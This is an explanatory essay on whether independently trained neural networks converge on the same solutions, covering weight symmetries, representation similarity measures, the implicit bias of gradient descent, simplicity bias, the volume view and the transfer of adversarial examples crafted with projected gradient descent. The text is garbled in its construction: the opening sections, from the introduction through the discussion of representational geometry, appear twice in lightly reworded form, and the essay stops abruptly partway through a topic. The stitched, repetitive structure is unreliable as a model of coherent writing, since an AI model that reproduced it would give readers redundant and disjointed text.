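# Whether gradient descent finds shared or idiosyncratic solutions, and what the transfer of adversarial examples shows

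## What would it mean for two training runs to find the same solution?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples to search for good values of the weights. For most networks, many different settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and a training run, which goes from random starting weights to final ones, ends at a single setting. How much two runs have in common is an open question. They might reach much the same solution, or each might reach one that no other run would reproduce. Part of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. An alteration designed to fool one network often fools others that weren't used to design it.

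Most of the experiments use image classifiers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The network receives the pixel values of an image and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

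The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's answers are on the training examples. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeats:

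θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is a small step size. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images for every step would be slow, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of images and draws a fresh batch for the next step.

Chance therefore enters a run through the starting weights and the order of the data, both of which are fixed by a number called the seed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained one kind of network on handwritten digits five times with different seeds. Four of the runs misclassified 0.77% of the test digits and the fifth 0.83%. The runs made similar numbers of errors, but we can't tell from these figures whether they got the same digits wrong.

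### Why many solutions fit the same data

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 2. Fitting this example perfectly requires only that the weights add up to 2, so (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7) all work. For the new input (1, 0), these three models predict 1, 2 and −5.

Real networks are in the same position on a far larger scale. One of the networks in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, has a single hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 weights, and was trained on 50,000 images. Each training example with a single target number imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation generally removes one dimension from the set of perfect fits. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, showed that with n weights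 and d such examples, and n larger than d, the perfect fits (if there are any) form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions rather than isolated points. For the 512-unit network, ten output scores per image make 500,000 equations, which would leave about 700,000 independent directions in which the weights could move without spoiling the fit. This figure is meant only as an order of magnitude, since Cooper's proof assumes smooth units and ReLU has a corner.

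Solutions on such a surface can differ greatly in quality. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, a well-known image network, on CIFAR-10 with all the labels replaced by random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance for ten classes. With the true labels and otherwise comparable settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. A network flexible enough to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels could presumably also fit the correct training labels together with wrong labels on other images, a construction that Zhang and colleagues mention for simpler models. So perfect fits that are useless on new images very probably exist, but ordinary training does not end at them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle. Whatever makes a training method favour some fits over others is called its inductive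 bias.

### Four senses of "same"

Two training runs could find the same solution in four senses. The trained networks might have the same weights. They might give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, meaning new pictures from the same source as the training set. They might give the same outputs on unusual inputs, such as noise, distorted pictures or adversarial examples. Or they might have the same internal features, so that the same patterns in an image activate their hidden units. Two networks can match in one of these ways and differ in another, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one kind of match as evidence of another.

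Identical weights are far too much to ask. Take two units in a hidden layer and swap them, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The list of weights is now different, yet every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the algebra. Let a layer compute σ(Wz + b) from its input z, where W holds the incoming weights, b a constant for each unit and σ the nonlinear function, and let V hold the weights of the next layer. For any reordering matrix P,

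V σ(Wz + b) = V PᵀP σ(Wz + b) = (V Pᵀ) σ(PWz + Pb)

The first step holds because PᵀP is the identity, and the second because σ acts on each unit separately. A network with weights PW, Pb and VPᵀ therefore computes the same function as one with W, b and V. A layer of 512 units has 512! such arrangements, roughly 10¹¹⁶⁶. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ arrangements for a network with three such layers, and compare this with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. The seed alone determines which arrangement a run ends at.

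Reordering is just one of these symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, which gives a continuous family of equivalent networks. In a tanh network, flipping the signs of both a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow a group of matrix transformations that cancel out. Comparing raw weights is therefore close to meaningless without first removing the symmetries.

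Outputs are easier to compare, because an output score for "bird" means the same thing in every network. The usual measure is prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks choose the same class. Agreement has to be judged relative to accuracy, because two networks that are each right on 95% of the test images can disagree on at most 10% of them, even if their errors are unrelated. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high agreement on a given set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy. Networks tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data.

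Internal features are compared through representations, the lists of activations that a network produces at some layer for each input. There is no reason to expect unit 7 in one network to correspond to unit 7 in another, so the common measures compare relations between inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then scores how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Reordering the units or rotating the whole space of activations leaves the score unchanged. For each input, the shared-nearest-neighbours measure finds the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculates how much the two sets overlap. The score is the average overlap over all inputs.

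Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different representations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) starts with XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights produced six distinct two-unit networks that solve it. They fall into two families that solve the task by computing different functions, and the representations of one family are nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The researchers then enlarged the networks without changing what they compute. A hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero contributes nothing to the output but is still part of the representation, and duplicating and rescaling such units can change the representation almost arbitrarily. This produced networks with exactly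 the same function and nearly uncorrelated representations, as well as networks with different functions and highly correlated representations.

I would not read too much into the enlarged networks, which came from deliberate construction.

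## What would it mean for two training runs to find the same solution?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training uses examples to search for good weights. A training run starts from random weights and ends at a single setting, though for most networks many different settings fit the examples equally well. How similar two runs' solutions are is an open question. They might be much the same, or each might be one that no other run would reproduce. Part of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. An alteration designed to fool one network often fools others that were not used to design it.

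Most of the experiments use image classifiers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The network receives the pixel values of an image and passes them through layers of units. Each unit adds up the values from the layer below, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

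The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's answers are on the training examples. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeats:

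θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is a small step size. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images for every step would be slow, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of images and takes a different batch for the next step.

Chance therefore enters a run through the starting weights and the order of the data. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained one network design on handwritten digits five times with different seeds. Four of the runs misclassified 0.77% of the test digits and the fifth 0.83%. The runs made similar numbers of errors, but these error rates don't show whether they got the same digits wrong.

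### Why many solutions fit the same data

Models can fit the training data perfectly and still disagree on new inputs, even when they have only two weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 2. This example determines only the sum of the weights, so any pair that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) or (−5, 7). For the new input (1, 0), these three models predict 1, 2 and −5.

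Real networks are in the same position on a far larger scale. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units, and 1,209,866 weights in total, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, showed that when a network has n weights and d training examples, each with a single target number, and n is larger than d, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly (if there are any) form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. This is because each example imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation generally removes one dimension. For the 512-unit network, ten output scores per image make 500,000 equations, which would leave about 700,000 independent directions in which the weights could move and still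 fit the data perfectly. This figure is rough, because Cooper's proof assumes smooth units and ReLU has a corner.

Solutions that fit the training data equally well can perform very differently on new images. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a small version of Inception, an image network, on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. A network flexible enough to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels could presumably also fit the correct training labels together with wrong labels on other pictures, a construction that Zhang and colleagues mention for linear models. So some solutions very probably fit the correct training labels perfectly but are useless on new images, and ordinary training does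 not end at them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle. Whatever makes a training method favour some fits over others is called its inductive bias.

### Four senses of "same"

Two training runs could find the same solution in several senses. The trained networks might have the same weights. They might give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, meaning new pictures from the same source as the training set. They might also give the same outputs on unusual inputs, such as noise, distorted pictures or adversarial examples. Or they might have the same internal features, so that the same patterns in an image activate their hidden units. Evidence that two networks match in one of these ways isn't necessarily evidence that they match in another.

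Identical weights are far too much to ask. Take two units in a hidden layer and swap them, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The list of weights is now different, yet every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the algebra. Let a layer compute σ(Wz + b) from its input z, where W holds the incoming weights, b a constant for each unit and σ the nonlinear function, and let V hold the weights of the next layer. For any reordering matrix P,

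V σ(Wz + b) = V PᵀP σ(Wz + b) = (V Pᵀ) σ(PWz + Pb)

The first step holds because PᵀP is the identity, and the second because σ acts on each unit separately. The weights PW, Pb and VPᵀ therefore compute exactly the same function as W, b and V. The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, roughly 10¹¹⁶⁶. For a network with three such layers, Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ arrangements, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Which arrangement a run reaches depends only on the seed.

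Reordering is one of these symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Any positive factor works in place of two, so there is a continuous family of equivalent networks. In a tanh network, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow a group of matrix transformations that cancel out. We therefore learn very little from comparing two networks' weights unless we first account for these symmetries.

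Outputs are easier to compare, because a score for "bird" means the same thing in every network. The usual measure is prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks choose the same class. Agreement has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because two networks that are each right on 95% of the test images can disagree on at most 10% of them, even if their errors are unrelated. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high agreement may only mean the inputs were easy, and that networks tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data.

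Comparing the internal features of two networks means comparing their representations, the activations each network produces at some layer for a given input. Unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another, so the common measures compare relations between inputs. For each network, centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then scores how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Reordering the units or rotating the activation space doesn't change the score. For each input, the shared-nearest-neighbours measure finds the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network. It reports how much the two sets overlap, averaged over all inputs.

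Networks that compute identical functions can have very different representations, as Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Their example is XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights produced six distinct two-unit networks that solve it. These fall into two families that compute different functions, though both get the task right, and the representations of one family are nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The researchers then enlarged the networks without changing what they compute. A hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero doesn't affect the output but is still part of the representation, so duplicating and rescaling such a unit can move the representation towards that of the other family. The resulting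 networks had nearly uncorrelated representations despite computing exactly the same function.

The enlarged networks were built deliberately, so they show what is possible but not what training usually does. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights can remove the ambiguity and leave one geometry. The inference is safer when outputs differ. According to Klabunde and colleagues, two networks that give different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

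The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* uses "path dependence" for the broader issue of how strongly a network's behaviour depends on the details of its training. One component is variation between seeds, which the essay considers for both behaviour and internal representations. A reader's comment on the essay points out that a single clear disagreement proves two networks different, but proving them equivalent would mean checking basically all inputs.

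### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Searching for adversarial examples is a systematic way to explore unusual inputs. The search starts from an image x with the correct label y and adds a change δ, which has one number for each pixel value. x + δ is an adversarial example if the network gives its highest score to a class other than y and δ is within a set of permitted changes. The most common rule is that no entry of δ may exceed a budget ε in size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for resistance to such attacks, adds the condition that the budget must be small enough to keep the true label the same, so that the network's answer is wrong.

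Their standard budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The standard budget for ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is half that, 4/255.

Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have average magnitude m. If every input changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 96m, though no single value has changed noticeably.

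The standard method for finding a good δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the same calculus as training with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

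The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original image back to that limit. For training on CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. A value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 14, but the projection limits the change to 8. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of size ε, which takes less computation but produces a weaker attack.

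An image has many distinct adversarial examples that raise the loss about equally. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. Evidence that one of these examples fools a second network is therefore not yet evidence about the rest.

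### The puzzle of shared errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues asked in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early report on adversarial examples, how a network that does well on new images can fail on images indistinguishable from them. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. That would explain why ordinary testing misses them, but not why two networks fail on the same ones.

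Adversarial examples made on one network often fool others, which may even give the same wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) explains why this is surprising. Gradient descent is not a sophisticated algorithm, so one might expect the first solution it reaches to have "idiosyncratic quirks" on inputs outside the training set. Davis compares it to a program thrown together until it passes a set of tests, which is likely to have bugs in whatever the tests did not cover. If adversarial examples were bugs of this kind, we would not expect them to transfer, because it "seems unlikely that different hastily cobbled-together programs would have the same bug."

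Programmers who learned from the same textbook and worked from the same flawed specification might well write the same bug without copying each other. Similarly, separately trained networks commonly share training images, often share an architecture, and are nearly always trained with some form of gradient descent. Any of these could cause a shared error.

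## Why would gradient descent favour some solutions over others?

Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the loss, and a network with more weights than training examples has many directions that don't. The consequences already appear with two weights. Take the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, this time with the input (1, 2) and the target 5 as its only training example. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly. The squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

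2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2)

The factor in front shrinks as the fit improves, but the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). A run from (0, 0) can therefore reach only points of the form (t, 2t), and it fits the data at (1, 2). A run from (2, −1) can reach only points (2 + t, −1 + 2t), and it ends at (3, 1).

Both runs fit the training example. They also both predict 10 on the new input (2, 4), a multiple of the training input. On the new input (2, −1), the first run predicts 0 and the second predicts 5. This input is at right angles to the training input (1, 2), so no step changes the weights' component in that direction, and the second run keeps the component it started with. The two solutions therefore agree wherever the data constrain the weights, and the rest of each solution depends on its starting weights.

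Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that on any underdetermined least-squares problem, gradient descent from the origin ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Here that fit is (1, 2), which has a length of about 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1). Runs that start very close to zero therefore end very close to each other. Weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights that many training recipes include, has a similar effect. It shrinks the leftover component a little at every step, and fitting the data does not restore it, so both runs would end at the same point, just short of (1, 2).

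Deep networks are harder to analyse, because the weights in different layers multiply one another and the gradient changes direction as the weights grow. Existing proofs cover simplified networks. In some of these, the final solution does not depend on the starting weights, while in others a small difference in those weights determines which solution training reaches.

### The maximum-margin classifier

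The best-known case of forgetting is a linear classifier, which has a single layer of weights w and decides between two classes by the sign of w·x. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly. If we reverse the sign of every input from the second class, a correct answer always means w·x > 0. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w·x)), keeps falling as w·x rises but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights larger for as long as it runs, but only their direction determines the classifier's answers.

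Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the smallest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the growing first term eventually swamps it, along with any trace of the starting weights.

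The examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient because each example with score w·x contributes roughly in proportion to e^(−w·x). If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first contributes about seven times as much as the second. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 100 and 120, and the first contributes almost 500 million times as much. From then on, only the examples closest to the boundary affect its direction.

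The theorem holds for any starting point, provided that the data are separable, the step size is small enough, and the loss has an exponential tail like the logistic loss. It implies that any two runs reach the same boundary if they continue for long enough. This can take very long because the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Real runs stop before the effect of the starting point has disappeared. The result is also specific to plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

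A large margin helps to explain why the classifier does well on new data, because standard theorems bound the error of classifiers with large margins (*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, 2022). But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues object in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that a maximum-margin classifier resists small changes to its inputs by construction, whereas small adversarial changes easily fool real networks. So deep networks can't simply be converging to the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the training images.

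### Simple functions first

Another possibility, conjectured in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), is that networks learn simple functions before complex ones and stop once the simple ones are good enough. If so, a simple model should account for everything the network gets right early in training. The paper tested this by training a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, to classify CIFAR pictures and comparing it with shallower convolutional networks. The part of the large network's performance that the shallow networks explained stayed constant even when the large network began to overfit its training data, so it had kept the simple functions while adding to them. The paper leaves the measure of complexity open, since the right one may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

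Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proved a version of this for some two-layer networks with random Gaussian inputs, under extra assumptions about how SGD runs. The correct answer depends on only a few of the d inputs, and the network learns to use these in sequence. The training time depends on the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs the network has to learn at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those already learned, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the training time grows roughly as d² for the first function and d³ for the second. With 100 inputs, d² is ten thousand and d³ is a million. Two runs on a function of the first kind would learn it in similar stages, whatever their seeds.

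To test how far the preference for simplicity goes, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. In their theorem, the first input is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, so one straight cut separates them. The second input also determines the class, but it needs two cuts because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. The remaining inputs are noise. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, they proved that SGD soon reaches a very low test error while relying almost entirely on the first input. With d inputs, the weights on the first end up larger than those on the second by a factor of roughly √d. The result holds with high probability over the random starting weights, so nearly all runs end up relying on the same input.

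Their experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. In one, each picture had a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four large image networks of different designs learned to use the digit and ignored the photograph. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their output, though one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. The preference persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In a dataset whose simple feature was right for 95% of examples and whose complex features were right for all of them, small networks still used the simple one and reached about 95% on the test set.

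Simplicity bias predicts that two training runs will rely on the same feature and therefore share the same weakness. Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on their synthetic data all had essentially the same universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on most inputs. But they had designed the datasets so that one feature was clearly the simplest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer. In natural photographs, it is much less clear that one sufficient feature is simpler than all the others, and simplicity bias doesn't predict which feature a network will use when several are equally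 simple.

### The volume view

A rival explanation gives gradient descent very little credit. Perhaps simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, so that almost any method of finding a fit would find one of them. Draw the weights of a network at random and let P(f) be the probability that it computes the function f. Now discard every draw that fails to fit the training data S. By Bayes' rule, the probability of f among the remaining draws is

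P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits, where P(S) is the total probability of fitting. The training data only remove functions. All the preferences among those that remain come from P(f), which is a property of the architecture and of the distribution of the random weights.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared these probabilities with what SGD finds. They trained a two-hidden-layer network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and recorded each run's answers on the same 100 test images. Of the about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, a few tens accounted for 90% of the runs. They then estimated P(f | S) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width. The same few tens of sets dominated, and the two probabilities for a given set usually agreed to within a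 factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

These numbers are weaker evidence for shared solutions than they look, because a function here is defined by its answers to the 100 test images. Each run got only about two of them wrong. Mingard and colleagues also found that some images were far more likely to cause errors than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. If six images were in doubt, there would be at most 64 sets of answers. The experiment therefore shows that the same images were hard across runs, and that SGD produced each answer on the doubtful ones with about the same probability as random weights would. It compares the networks only on ordinary test images.

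A more direct test is to train without gradients. Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew weights at random until a network fit the training data, a method called guess and check, and reported that such networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts this result and a challenge from Peleg and Hein, who found confounding factors in the experiment. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

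Alexander and colleagues then settled the matter for a simpler problem, that of recovering a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few. The model is a product of several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. Two theorems point in opposite directions:

- As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the training data. This holds for linear models and for antisymmetric functions such as tanh.
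- As the depth grows, guess and check becomes perfect. This holds for linear models with normalised Gaussian weights.

A product of a few very wide random matrices behaves like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured part carries no information about the rest. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, which already resembles the answer. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth in the experiments. Random sampling doesn't favour good solutions in wide, shallow models of this kind, so at least there the preference comes from gradient descent and its small starting weights.

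The architecture can also favour some functions before any training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and found that they favour simple functions only if they contain certain components, such as ReLU, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations). Networks can be built from other components to favour functions of any chosen complexity. Most popular architectures contain the components that favour simplicity, so two of them could share a bias even if gradient descent contributed nothing.

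The newest support for the volume view comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They analyse what they call the dumbest possible learner, which picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings, within fixed bounds, that fit the training data. Suppose the network is a ReLU network of width W and depth D, and a smaller one of width w and depth d could already explain the data. With n training examples, the share of new inputs on which the learner is wrong is then at most of the order of

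w · d · W · D / n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. A large network has about W²D weights, so the bound replaces one factor of W by the much smaller w·d. The proof counts volumes. Each small network corresponds to a large region of the big network's weight space in which the function stays nearly the same, and these regions dwarf the settings that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. A weaker version of the bound survives if someone corrupts some of the labels.

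When the bound is small, two runs of this learner must agree closely on nearly all new inputs. The theorem doesn't contradict the result about wide matrices, because the bound grows with W and, for a fixed number of examples, becomes useless once the network is wide enough. The theorem also doesn't constrain what the networks do on rare inputs, so both could meet the bound and still fail on entirely different adversarial examples.

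### Aligned representations in deep linear networks

Runs that compute the same function can still have different internal representations, and the randomness in SGD may help to make these representations alike. For example, a model with two layers of one weight each predicts b·a·x. If the best slope is 4, the pairs (a, b) = (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all compute the same function. If noise in the labels leaves an error r on some example, the squared length of the gradient for that example is 4r²x²(a² + b²). The factor a² + b² is 8 for (2, 2) and 17 for the other two pairs. Earlier work had shown that SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if it minimised the loss plus a small penalty on this squared length. The penalty therefore favours (2, 2), although all three pairs have the same loss.

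*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) extends this to deep linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. The title refers to the hypothesis that large models trained on different data converge to similar representations. Each network in the paper sits between two fixed, invertible matrices that represent the rest of a larger network. Two layers are perfectly aligned if, for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their representations is the same in both layers, up to a constant factor. This corresponds to a CKA score of 1. The theorem allows two networks to differ in width, depth and the fixed matrices around them. Their inputs may also differ by an invertible linear transformation, as a crude model of two views of the same data. If both networks minimise the loss with the penalty, every layer of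 one is perfectly aligned with every layer of the other.

Nearly all the solutions that minimise the loss alone lack this property, because one can insert any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next without changing the function. The penalty selects the aligned ones. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result:

- **Gradient flow.** With infinitely small steps the penalty vanishes. In the two-weight model, b² − a² then never changes, so a run that starts with a difference of 15 can end only at (1, 4) or its mirror image (−1, −4).
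- **Weight decay.** If a penalty on the weights decides instead, the hidden layers depend on how the inputs were transformed.
- **Transformed labels.** The representations are unaffected by changes to the inputs but not by changes to the labels.
- **Incomplete training.** A network can get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its lowest.
- **Different information.** Each network may have access to features that the other's data lack.
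- **Sharp solutions.** The aligned solution can lie where the loss curves so steeply that SGD's steps are too large to settle there.

Weight decay breaks the alignment between networks with different views of the data. But it should still favour the same representation, up to a rotation, in two runs that differ only in their seeds, because Ziyin and Chuang's formula for its solution depends on the data and the depth but not on the starting weights. Consistent with this, Theiss and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest weights can leave a single geometry.

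The theorem describes the minimisers of the modified loss, but no one has yet proved that SGD reaches them. It also assumes that prediction errors are independent of the inputs, which is unlikely for photographs. Ziyin and Chuang themselves cite a CKA score of around 0.2 for real models, far below 1.

The data alone could also make representations converge, whatever the training method, if networks contain a model of the process that generates their data and that process has only one smallest model. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies this with transducers, abstract machines that take in actions, update a hidden state and produce outputs. For linear transducers, the smallest machines that produce nearly the same behaviour also have nearly the same structure. Under mild conditions, the same holds for predictive transducers,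 in which the last state, action and output determine the next state. But unrestricted transducers with the same behaviour can have structures that no approximate mapping connects. Whether this applies to real networks depends on which kind of machine they contain, if any.

### When several features would do

An object in a photograph usually has several features that identify it well. A car has wheels, headlights and windows, and any of these might be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, argue that a network learns only some of these features in each training run, and that its starting weights determine which.

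In their simplest example, there are two classes with two features each. 80% of the images contain both features of the correct class, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. A network trained by gradient descent quickly learns one feature per class, either being equally likely. It can then classify 90% of the training images: all those with both features and half of those with one. Once the network classifies these images confidently, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the missing features, so it memorises those images by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

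Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for two-layer convolutional networks with a smoothed ReLU, trained on data with many classes and two features per class. If μ is the share of images with only one clear feature, then with high probability a run fits all the training data and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. Averaging the outputs of a modest number of runs cuts the error below 0.001μ, because together the runs have learned all the features.

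The starting weights can have such a large effect because the smoothed ReLU rises slowly near zero. In the paper's main example, it grows as the fourth power of its input, so its slope grows as the cube. If a hidden unit starts out twice as well aligned with the wheels as with the headlights, the gradient towards the wheels is about eight times as strong, and training widens the gap.

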